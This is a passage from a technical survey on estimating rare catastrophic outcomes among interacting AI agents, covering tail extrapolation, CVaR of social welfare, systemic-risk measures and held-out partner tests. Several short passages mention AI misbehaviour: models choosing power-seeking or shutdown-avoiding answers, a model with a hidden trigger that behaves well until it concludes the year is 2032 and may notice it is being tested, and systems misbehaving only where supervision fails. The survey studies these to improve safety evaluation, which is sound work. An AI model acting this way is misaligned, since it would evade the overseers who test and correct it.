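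The evaluator can detect either bias by comparing the product with a direct count from complete episodes. In 5,000 complete episodes of the example, the milestone estimate predicts about one catastrophe, but about ten would occur. If the catastrophe is too rare to count, the evaluator can make the same comparison at a less severe stage that plain sampling can reach, although agreement there does not guarantee that the estimates for later stages are right.

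## Extrapolating from near misses to unseen catastrophes

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both make catastrophes happen more often in the test. This is sometimes impossible, for instance when the evaluator can't tell which partners are dangerous and the simulator can't copy episodes partway through. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately inducing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation. An evaluator can instead measure how close each test case came to catastrophe, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend it to cases rarer than any in the test.

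### A line through the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, to predict how dangerous the worst of n queries in deployment would be after testing a much smaller number m. A single response is either harmful or not, so they based the severity score on each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a response to it will be harmful.

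For interacting agents, an encounter (a partner together with a scenario) would take the place of the query, and p would be the probability that the encounter ends in mutual destruction. The method then has four steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Rank the scores, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all encounters score above the i-th highest.
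3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of encounters scoring above ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a broad class of distributions, log S is nearly linear in the score at high enough scores.

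Suppose the evaluator of a safer crisis game measures p for 999 encounters. The highest value is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4.

| Share of encounters at least this dangerous | Score ψ | Probability of mutual destruction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Tenth highest in the test |
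| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Highest in the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |

If the same line held for the whole population, the catastrophe rate (the average p) would be about one in 130,000, and roughly 40% of it would come from encounters more dangerous than any in the test. Running each of the 999 encounters once would have a 99% chance of showing no catastrophes.

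### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling any responses. They compared the line with a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

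| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line, in orders of magnitude | Average error of the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p of the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A minority of bad misses must account for much of that average, because 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the normal distribution's in 72%. These underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

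The errors were much smaller when the probabilities were larger. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had raised that probability above 50%.

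All these tests involved single models, deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and deployment queries from the same source as the test queries. The main obstacle to using the method with interacting agents is probably the work needed to measure p. An evaluator could describe one tense moment to a language model and measure, in a single run, the probability that it orders a retaliatory strike. But this covers only one move, and whether the crisis ends in mutual destruction also depends on how the agents reached that moment and what the other side does next.

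Scoring whole episodes requires running each encounter many times. Jones and colleagues measured p by repeated sampling, drawing 100 responses per query and 500 for some substances. In a crisis simulation, running 1,000 encounters 100 times each would take 100,000 episodes, and 100 episodes per encounter are far too few to distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Plain sampling with the same 100,000 episodes would measure the original crisis game's 0.2% rate with a standard error of 7% of that rate. Extrapolation is therefore most attractive when the score takes little computation, or when the catastrophe is much rarer than in that game.

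Angell and colleagues criticise the original method for relying on hand-crafted stand-ins for each query's risk. They instead apply extreme value theory to their importance-sampling estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on untested queries. They also found that harmless rewording can change a query's p by several orders of magnitude. If crisis scenarios are as sensitive to wording, an evaluator who writes each one only once will miss much of the tail.

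### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum analyse why the line misses. They split the error in the forecast of the highest deployment score into parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − gap from missing kinds.

The noise comes from treating a test score's rank as an exact measure of its rarity. The forecast treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but a score that high might really occur once in 300 encounters or once in 5,000. This error affects every model in the same way, apart from scale, and makes the forecast too high on average. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail equals the expected highest score of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. A different rule for assigning rarity to the scores can remove this bias, but not the noise.

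Curvature matters because real tails are rarely straight. If the scores rise faster than the fitted line beyond the test's range, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. It is hard to tell which will happen from ten points at the edge of the data.

The last part arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test happened to miss. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast falls short by however far the worst of the rare kind exceeds the worst of the rest. If the rare kind is a fraction ε of all inputs, the probability that it is absent from m test inputs but present among N deployment inputs is

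(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Noise biases the forecast upwards, but the other errors can outweigh it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining p as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only about a third of cases using model-written queries, so their result does not carry over to every kind of prompt.

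### Why nineteen partners cannot reveal the twentieth

A test that doesn't include a hair-trigger partner is missing a kind of input. Suppose that p is the probability that a partner answers an ambiguous move with an all-out attack, and that such an attack always leads to mutual destruction. As before, one partner in twenty is hair-trigger, with a p of 4%, but ordinary partners are no longer perfectly safe. In a test of nineteen ordinary partners, the highest p is 0.01%, the tenth highest is 0.001%, and the ten highest scores again lie on a straight line.

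According to that line, only about one partner in a million is as dangerous as a hair-trigger partner, but the true figure is one in twenty. You can't see this error from the fit, because the line passes through every point.

Fitting a better curve would not help, because the nineteen partners would have produced the same scores if the twentieth had been as safe as they are. Any method that uses only those scores must therefore give the same forecast whether the twentieth partner is safe or hair-trigger, although the right answer is different. Nineteen randomly drawn partners include no hair-trigger partner 38% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 59 partners, as calculated earlier.

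Adding one hair-trigger partner to the test doesn't fix the forecast either:

| Partners in the test | Forecast p for the most dangerous partner in 1,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ordinary | 0.18% | 4% |
| The same 19 and one hair-trigger | 72% | 4% |

In the second row, the line is fitted to nine low scores and one very high one, so it is far too steep and predicts partners much worse than any that exist. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that the fit can be unstable in this way when the test is expected to contain only a few inputs of the rare kind. An evaluator who sees one score far above the rest should treat that partner as a separate kind and estimate that kind's share and catastrophe rate directly.

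### Training the agent so that its tail can be forecast

If common inputs carry no information about rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment risk scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. The model could, however, become more predictable by becoming riskier. In an early trial, a model that was supposed to keep a password secret became easier to forecast, but its highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by ignoring any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a risk score.

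They also tried the method on an agent that had to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. The risk score was regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff fell short of the best possible. Most layouts had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. A test of 96 layouts has a 14% chance of including at least one trap-filled layout, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has a 95% chance.

| Result on the grid | Training for an accurate forecast | Training for higher payoffs only |
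|---|---|---|
| Squared forecast error divided by | 14 | 15 |
| The same, with a correction fitted to the forecasts afterwards | 52 | 26 |
| Increase in average payoff | 27% | 18% |
| Worst regret divided by | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Ordinary training without the correction improved the forecast just as much, presumably because an agent that handles traps well has a shorter tail to predict. The correction alone, applied to the original agent, reduced the squared error by a factor of 6. The password experiment is stronger evidence for the method because it reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, while no alternative achieved a factor of 6. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

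The grid had only one agent. In the crisis game, the equivalent would be training the tested agent against many partners, some of them hair-trigger, until its results against a few ordinary partners predicted its worst results against the rest. This could work only to the extent that the tested agent's own behaviour affects the outcome, because the training doesn't change the partners. It also requires having hair-trigger partners to train against. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on new examples of the kinds used in training, so their results do not show that the forecast would hold for a kind of partner nobody had thought of.

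### Estimating from inside the model

Another approach is to look for the rare event in the model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has a given property, on a precisely specified input distribution, when the event is too rare for random sampling. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem. One reason it gives is that a system trying to evade human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail.

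In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise that it was being tested. A method that examines the model's internals might find the parts that check the date and work out what would happen if every check succeeded, without needing a convincing article. Similarly, where the danger lies in the tested agent, an evaluator might find the branch that leads to war without having the partner that triggers it.

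The experiments so far are much more modest. Wu and Hilton used transformers, the type of network behind language models, with one, two or four layers. The "catastrophe" was that the model's top choice after a string of randomly drawn tokens was a particular token. These events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, and obtained the true probabilities from 4.3 billion runs.

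The best internal method tested records the activations just before the model's output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial cases from n runs, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the token. The method performed better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and the recombined cases then misrepresent what the model does. Parulekar and Liu found that this mainly causes overestimates of rare events. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their splitting method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety evaluator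 might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason, but should then report the result as a cautious figure and not as a best estimate.

Later theoretical work has gone back to simpler networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly outperform random sampling for wide networks with random weights. The researchers expect trained networks to be much harder, because training creates structure that the method would have to find.

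Interaction between agents adds further difficulties. Wu and Hilton's events depend on one run of one model, whereas in a crisis each agent's output becomes part of the other's input each turn. When an audience member raised complex, interactive threats, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle repeated sampling and calls to outside programs, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious". The evaluator would also need access to the internals of every agent whose behaviour matters, including those that belong to other companies.

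In a game where both players choose once, without communicating, an evaluator can record 1,000 choices by each and combine them into a million valid pairings. *GT-HarmBench* combined recorded answers in this way. This recombination is unreliable in a crisis with several turns, because each side's choices can depend on what the other has done. One side's launch may be a response to the other's mobilisation, so pairing it with a calm opponent from another episode creates a war that would never have happened. Pairing two restrained sides from different episodes can also hide a war that would have happened.

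## Reporting how bad the tail is: conditional value at risk of social welfare

A catastrophe rate measures how often episodes fall beyond a threshold, but not how far beyond it they fall. Mean welfare reflects severity but dilutes it with all the ordinary episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages welfare over only the worst fraction a of episodes, such as the worst 1%. CVaR doesn't require a definition of catastrophe, but the evaluator has to choose the fraction a, and a poor choice can hide the catastrophes or make very different agents look the same.

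### Value at risk and CVaR

CVaR builds on an older measure from finance, value at risk (VaR). If episodes are sorted from worst to best, the VaR at level a is the welfare of the episode a fraction a of the way up the list. In the crisis game, 0.2% of episodes have a welfare of −1,000 and the rest have 10, so the VaR is 10 at the 1% level and −1,000 at the 0.1% level.

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the smallest loss among the worst cases and CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, as the average loss among them. VaR therefore does not reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. If each side lost a million instead of 500 in mutual destruction, the VaR at 1% would still be 10.

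CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to a:

CVaR(a) = (1/a) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to a.

At the 1% level, the catastrophes fill the first 0.2 percentage points of the tail and ordinary episodes fill the other 0.8:

(0.002 × (−1,000) + 0.008 × 10) / 0.01 = −192.

The CVaR estimate from a test of n episodes is the average of the w lowest welfare scores, where w is a × n rounded down. A typical test of 10,000 episodes has 20 catastrophes, so its worst 100 episodes include 80 ordinary ones, and the average welfare across all 100 is −192.

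A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all episodes at or below the VaR. In the crisis game, every episode is at or below the 1% VaR of 10, so the shortcut wrongly returns the overall mean, 7.98. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that most definitions give the same value for continuous distributions but can differ when the distribution has jumps. A yes-or-no catastrophe always creates such jumps, so an evaluator should check which definition a software package uses.

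Conventions for the sign and level also vary. Here, CVaR is the average of the lowest welfare values, so a low CVaR is bad, and the level is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. Papers that measure losses average the highest values instead, and some define the level as the fraction outside the tail, so their "CVaR at 99%" is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes.

### CVaR as the worst reweighting

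CVaR is also the lowest mean welfare that reweighting the episodes can produce, if no episode's weight may exceed 1/a and the average weight is 1. At the 1% level, the maximum weight is 100, so the worst reweighting makes catastrophes 100 times as common, or 20% of episodes. Mean welfare is then 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 10 = −192 again. *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence, known as the dual form, to train groups of agents.

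The dual form is useful when the evaluator is unsure of the partner population. At the 5% level, no weight can exceed 20, which is just enough to turn a population with 5% hair-trigger partners into one made up entirely of them. The tested agent's mean welfare against hair-trigger partners is 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−1,000) = −30.4, which equals the CVaR at 5% for the original population.

More generally, CVaR at level a is a lower limit on mean welfare under any partner mix in which no partner is more than 1/a times as common as assumed. The limit can be very cautious. At 1% it is −192, although no such mix could bring the mean below −30.4, because the limit also reflects worse luck within encounters. The limit does not cover a partner missing from the reference distribution, because a share of zero stays zero when multiplied.

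### Choosing the level

| Level | VaR | Catastrophes as a share of the tail | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all episodes) | 10 | 0.2% | 7.98 |
| 10% | 10 | 2% | −10.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 4% | −30.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 20% | −192 |
| 0.1% | −1,000 | 100% | −1,000 |

At the 10% level, CVaR averages each catastrophe with 49 ordinary episodes, and the result, −10.2, looks only mildly bad. At the 0.1% level, the tail contains only catastrophes, so CVaR measures their severity but not their frequency. An agent with a catastrophe rate of 4% would also score −1,000 at that level.

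When the level a is above the catastrophe rate p, CVaR in this game is 10 − 1,010 × p/a. Mean welfare is 10 − 1,010 × p, so the two figures rank agents in the same order. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result: if the total probability of all outcomes short of the best is below the level, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. CVaR then makes the danger more visible but adds no information about which agent is safer.

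CVaR adds information when games differ in more than their catastrophe rates. The earlier variant in which 20.2% of episodes end in a stalemate worth 0 has the same mean as the crisis game, but its CVaR is 0 at both 10% and 1%, while the crisis game's is −10.2 at 10% and −192 at 1%.

Setting the level too high can also make the more dangerous agent look better. Suppose a second agent never causes mutual destruction, but 10% of its crises end in a costly standoff with a welfare of −20. Its CVaR is −20 at both the 10% and 1% levels, which is worse than the original agent's at 10% but far better at 1%. The ranking reverses at a level of about 6.7%. Reporting CVaR at several levels, alongside the catastrophe rate, lets readers see such reversals.

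### Whether the losses coincide

Evaluators can take the CVaR of the group's total payoff, or calculate each agent's CVaR separately and add them up. Research on training agents uses both kinds of measure. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) applies CVaR to the shared return of a team of drones, and *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the total cost across several local power networks. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), each agent has its own risk measure, which can be CVaR.

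The two calculations can give different results because the agents' worst episodes may not coincide. For example, in both of the following versions of the crisis game, each agent loses 500 in 0.2% of episodes and receives 5 in the rest. In the first version, the agents always lose together, as in the original game. In the second, they never do, so the total is −495 in 0.4% of episodes.

| At the 0.2% level | CVaR of the total | Sum of the two agents' CVaRs |
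|---|---|---|
| Losses in the same episodes | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Losses in separate episodes | −495 | −1,000 |

Each agent's results have the same distribution in both versions, so each agent's CVaR is −500 in both. Mean welfare is also the same, at 7.98, and only the CVaR of the total differs.

The CVaR of the total is never lower than the sum of the agents' own CVaRs. It averages the total over one set of episodes, while each agent's own CVaR uses the set that is worst for that agent. The two figures are equal when the same set of episodes is worst for everyone. Acerbi and Tasche make the same point about portfolios, whose overall risk equals the sum of the separate risks only if the same events can trigger all of them. The gap between the two figures therefore measures how far the agents' losses fail to coincide. In a zero-sum game, the total is always zero, so its CVaR is also zero and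 the gap is the full size of the sum.

This test works only if the level is low enough. At 1%, the CVaR of the total and the sum of the agents' CVaRs are both −192 in both versions. The worst 1% of episodes is large enough to include both agents' separate losses, so the same set is worst for each agent even though they never lose together. In this example, there is no gap at any level of 0.4% or higher. An evaluator who finds no gap at 1% or 10% should lower the level before concluding that the losses coincide, or count the episodes in which both agents were ruined.

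VaR is unsuitable for this comparison because the VaR of a total can be worse than the sum of the separate VaRs. At the 0.3% level in the second version, each agent's VaR is 5, so the separate VaRs sum to 10, but the VaR of the total is −495. Each agent's losses are just rare enough to fall outside its own VaR, but a loss by either agent is common enough to affect the VaR of the total.

### Total, minimum and Nash welfare

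Social welfare can be measured by the minimum payoff or by Nash welfare instead of the total payoff. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' payoffs (for two agents, the square root of their product). It rises with the total payoff and with how equally that total is divided.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports all three measures, and its results show how differently the measures can rate the same group. In one of the paper's games, five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. The most productive group collected 1,530 apples, an average return of about 300, but its poorest member earned nothing and its Nash welfare was 70. Another group collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the cleaning, and its Nash welfare was 270.

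Nash welfare can misrank outcomes when payoffs are negative, as they often are in catastrophes. If mutual destruction gives two agents −500 each and peace gives them 5 each, the products are 250,000 and 25, so the plain formula would rate mutual destruction far above peace. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to each payoff and treating anything still below zero as zero. With a constant of zero, which they use in most of their games, mutual destruction in the crisis game would score the same as a harmless stalemate, because each agent's payoff would count as zero in both.

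Cobben and colleagues measure each payoff from the worst possible one, which keeps the catastrophe at the bottom of the scale but requires the evaluator to know the worst possible payoff. Like the minimum, the product of these payoffs can't distinguish the ruin of one agent from the ruin of both, because it is zero in either case.

The following table compares the measures in the two versions of the crisis game. Nash welfare is calculated from gains above −500.

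| What the evaluator records in each episode | CVaR at 0.2%: losses together | CVaR at 0.2%: losses apart | CVaR at 1%: losses together | CVaR at 1%: losses apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | −1,000 | −495 | −192 | −192 |
| Payoff of the worst-off agent | −500 | −500 | −96 | −197 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0 | 404 | 303 |
| Payoff of the best-off agent | −500 | 5 | −96 | 5 |

At 1%, separate losses score worse than shared ones under both minimum and Nash welfare, because twice as many episodes contain a ruined agent when losses are separate. This ranking is reasonable if the aim is to protect every individual, but someone evaluating joint catastrophes would want the opposite ranking.

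The payoff of the best-off agent separates the two versions at both levels. It is very low only when every agent fares badly, which matches the definition of a joint catastrophe. An evaluator could therefore report its CVaR next to the CVaR of the total payoff, though it would be a terrible goal for a society. In large groups, it has the same weakness as requiring every party to fall below a threshold, since a disaster goes undetected if even one agent fares well.

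To study catastrophes, the evaluator should calculate welfare for each episode first and then look at the tail. Mohamed and colleagues instead average each agent's return over many episodes before they calculate welfare, which lets them recognise groups whose members take turns at a job that lowers their own return. In the crisis game, each agent's average is 3.99 whether or not the losses coincide, so all three of Mohamed and colleagues' measures would give the same values in both cases.

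### Estimating CVaR when the tail is nearly empty

CVaR doesn't remove the need to observe catastrophes. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the CVaR at 1% is the average of just ten. With two catastrophes, the expected number, the estimate is the correct −192. Each catastrophe more or less moves it by 101:

| Catastrophes in 1,000 episodes | Chance | Estimated CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 10 |
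| 1 | 27% | −91 |
| 2 | 27% | −192 |
| 3 | 18% | −293 |
| 4 or more | 14% | −394 or lower |

A test without catastrophes gives a CVaR of 10, the best possible score. Smaller tests are even less informative. A test of 80 episodes, for example, will usually contain no catastrophes, so its CVaR at the 10% level will usually be 10. Its CVaR at the 1% level can't be estimated, because 1% of 80 is less than one episode.

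At the 1% level, the CVaR estimate depends on the same count as the estimated catastrophe rate, so it needs just as many episodes. A lower level can also introduce bias. At 0.1%, the estimate from 1,000 episodes is the worst result, which averages about −864 over many tests, while the true value is −1,000.

If the evaluator has oversampled dangerous encounters, the tail has to contain a fraction a of the total weight instead of a fraction a of the episodes.

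Bourigault and colleagues reduce the number of queries by testing parts of an interaction separately. Their method applies when the evaluator can set up any step directly, for instance by giving a language model an earlier answer to review, without running everything that came before. It has three stages:

1. Sample every kind of step a few times, and use the results to build a rough model of the whole process.
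2. Calculate how much the variation in each step's outcome affects the CVaR estimate.
3. Spend most of the remaining queries on the steps with the largest effect, and calculate CVaR from these new samples.

A rarely reached step can matter much more than a common one. On a standard navigation task, the method had 76% lower mean squared error than complete runs with the same budget. When language models reviewed answers to financial questions over six calls, a more cautious version of the method had an error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than complete runs.

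The first stage can miss a rare outcome, and the method then neglects the step that causes it. To reduce this risk, Bourigault and colleagues' cautious version averages the targeted plan with one based on how often the process reaches each step. This helps with frequently visited steps, but both plans can neglect the same rarely visited step. In the crisis game, if a hair-trigger partner attacks 4% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 20 sampled responses will contain no attack.

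The tests covered single policies and workflows with a fixed, finite set of situations. To set up a step in a crisis between two agents, the evaluator would have to restore both agents' memories, as in multilevel splitting. Free conversation between language models has far too many possible situations to list, so the evaluator would first have to group those situations.

### What a known worst payoff adds

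The estimate from a clean test is reassuring because it assumes that the unseen part of the tail looks like the rest. An evaluator who knows the worst possible welfare can replace this assumption with a bound. After 1,497 episodes that all ended with a welfare of 10, the 95% upper bound on the share of worse outcomes is 0.2%. If no outcome can be below −1,000, then the CVaR at 1% is at least

10 − 1,010 × 0.002 / 0.01 = −192.

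The evaluator can therefore report that the CVaR at 1% is between −192 and 10. For 80 clean episodes, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −361 at 10% and −1,000 at 1%, so those episodes rule out no possible value of the CVaR at 1%.

Without a worst possible payoff, no number of episodes without a catastrophe can put a lower limit on CVaR. An outcome with a welfare of −10 million that occurs once in 100,000 episodes would lower the CVaR at 1% by about 10,000 points, and most tests of 50,000 episodes would miss it. A simulation's scoring rules usually set a worst payoff, but whoever wrote the rules chose its value. If mutual destruction reduced each agent's payoff by 5,000 instead of 500, the CVaR at 1% would be −1,992 even if the agents behaved the same way.

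### CVaR as a measure of reliability

Researchers first used CVaR in machine learning mainly as a training objective. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a standard way to report how reliable an agent is. One of the paper's metrics is the CVaR of a trained agent's scores over repeated runs with its policy fixed. Others apply CVaR to differences between training runs and to sudden drops in performance during training.

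They compared five algorithms on simulated robots and four on 60 Atari video games. On the robot tasks, the two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on both measures of reliability after training. On the Atari games, one algorithm had clearly better median scores than another but was no more reliable on many metrics and significantly less reliable on some. An evaluator who chooses an agent by typical performance therefore may not get the most reliable one.

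These tests used single agents and too few runs to reliably detect rare catastrophes. Each trained robot policy ran 30 times, which gives a 6% chance of observing an event as rare as mutual destruction in the crisis game. Chan and colleagues also compare algorithms by their average rank across tasks. Ranks allow comparison across tasks with different scales, but they discard the size of the losses, so an agent that occasionally does slightly worse than its rivals can rank the same as one that occasionally causes a disaster.

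### When CVaR and the catastrophe rate disagree

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) reports both CVaR and a catastrophe rate for interacting agents. Teams of five agents defended a simulated company network against a scripted intruder for 500 steps. The agents could, for example, block traffic between parts of the network or restore infected machines, which takes them offline. One team learned only from the simulator's security score. A second had the same design, with added limits on disruptive actions. A third added further safeguards, including extra emphasis on the worst episodes during training.

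Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, which is meant to indicate that the intruder has compromised many machines in a coordinated way.

| Team | Episodes | Mean score | CVaR at 10% | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on score only (MAPPO-GAT) | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% |
| With limits on disruption (C-MAPPO-GAT) | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% |
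| With further safeguards (ACD³-GAT) | 600 | −8,144 | −11,074 | 0.3% |
| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% |
| No action | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% |

The team trained only on the score had the best CVaR in the table, but about 21 of its 600 episodes were catastrophic. The team with limits had a much worse CVaR but no catastrophic episodes. Two further training runs per team showed the same pattern, with catastrophe rates of 6.3% for the score-only team and 0% for the team with limits.

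Dilution is part of the explanation, since catastrophes can make up at most 35% of the first team's worst tenth, but the teams differ more in their ordinary episodes. The second team's average score was below that of the first team's worst tenth, so its CVaR would have been worse whatever happened in the rare cases. CVaR also depends on the security score, while the catastrophe rate depends on alerts, and an episode can have a high alert level without being among the lowest scores.

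The catastrophe rate isn't necessarily the better guide. A team that did nothing, leaving the intruder unopposed, also had no catastrophic episodes, and it scored slightly better on both the mean and CVaR than the team with limits. The alert level may therefore be a poor indicator of how much damage the intruder did. The limits still achieved their direct purpose, as the team with them restored machines about 16 times per episode, within the limit of 50, while the team without them did so about 355 times.

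The evidence for a rate of zero is also modest. If the episodes were independent, 600 without a catastrophe would put an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate, but they came from only three training runs. The score covers only the defenders, so a catastrophe in this study is a failure of the whole defending team, not a joint catastrophe for everyone in the episode.

### Conditional measures for many agents

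CVaR of total welfare measures how bad the tail is for a group, but not which agents are involved. Economists have the same problem with banks, because a bank that looks safe by itself may fail exactly when all the others do. They address it with two measures that assess one part of the system when another part is in trouble.

CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole system, given that one particular bank is in distress. Economists usually report how far it is from the system's value at risk when that bank is in its normal state:

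ΔCoVaR = VaR(system, given that bank i is in distress) − VaR(system, given that bank i is in its normal state).

To apply this to agents, suppose all ten agents in a group are ruined together in 0.1% of episodes. Agent A is never ruined otherwise, but agent B is ruined alone in another 9.9% of episodes. Each ruined agent receives −500, and every other agent receives 5.

| Agent | Its own CVaR at 1% | VaR at 5% of the other nine agents' total payoff, given that this agent is ruined |
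|---|---|---|
| A | −45.5 | −4,500 |
| B | −500 | 45 |

B has the worse individual CVaR, but the rest of the group is nearly always fine when B is ruined. All the other agents are ruined whenever A is. The conditional figure therefore shows that A is the agent whose ruin accompanies the collapse.

This doesn't prove that A causes the collapse, since A may just be the last agent ruined. Economists can rarely test this by experiment, but an evaluator can replace A with another agent and rerun the episodes, as Huynh and colleagues did when they swapped one member of a group. The conditional figure is also hard to estimate, because A is ruined in only about ten of 10,000 episodes. The evaluator would probably need one of the rare-event methods to study what happens to the others.

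SRISK reverses the condition and measures how much capital one bank would lack if the whole market fell severely:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × E × (1 − L).

D is the bank's debt, E is the current market value of its shares, k is the share of its assets it should fund with its own capital, and L is the fraction of E the bank would be expected to lose in the crisis. A large, heavily indebted bank whose share price moves with the market has a high SRISK.

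Most AI agents have no equivalent of debt or capital, so the formula rarely applies directly, but an evaluator can still use the idea behind it by taking the worst fraction a of episodes for the group and averaging each agent's payoff over them. These averages add up exactly to the CVaR of total welfare, so they show how the agents share the losses in the tail. In the original crisis game at the 0.2% level, each agent's part is −500. If every catastrophe were instead a conquest with the same victim, the victim's part would be −500 and the other agent's would be 5.

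Large groups add a further problem if their members share a weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, develops a mathematical theory of many AI agents built on the same underlying model and shows that the shared model creates a minimum expected shortfall that remains however many agents join. Suppose each of 1,000 agents is ruined in 0.2% of episodes. If the failures are independent, about eight agents are ruined in a typical episode from the worst 0.2%, and the average payoff in those episodes is still about 1. If a shared fault ruins all the agents together, that average is −500.

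Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk and recommend limiting dependence on any one model. They use illustrative parameters and leave calibration to real systems as an open problem. Mixing models can also cause failures, as it did in the mixed groups that Huynh and colleagues tested. An evaluator therefore has to test both uniform and mixed groups, since sharing a model can make agents fail together but can also help them coordinate.

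## Testing against held-out partners and reporting the worst

CVaR doesn't distinguish bad episodes caused by dangerous partners from those caused by bad luck with safe ones. To separate the two, an evaluator can test the agent with one partner at a time, average the results over many episodes, and report the partner with the worst average. The partners should be held out from training, because an agent can learn to act safely with familiar partners but not with others. Melting Pot provides a detailed procedure for such tests, although its headline score averages the results instead of reporting the worst case.

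### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo and colleagues call the game itself, including its map, objects and rules, the substrate. They call the held-out partners the background population. Together they make a scenario:

substrate + background population = scenario.

Developers can train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but never with the background population, and the agents stop learning before the test. Leibo and colleagues compare the situation to that of a carmaker who doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The protocol therefore varies who fills the places in the game:

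| Mode | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly tested agents, with a few held-out partners | Whether the group's cooperation survives the arrival of strangers |
| Visitor | Mostly held-out partners, with a few tested agents | Whether the agent adapts to other agents' conventions |
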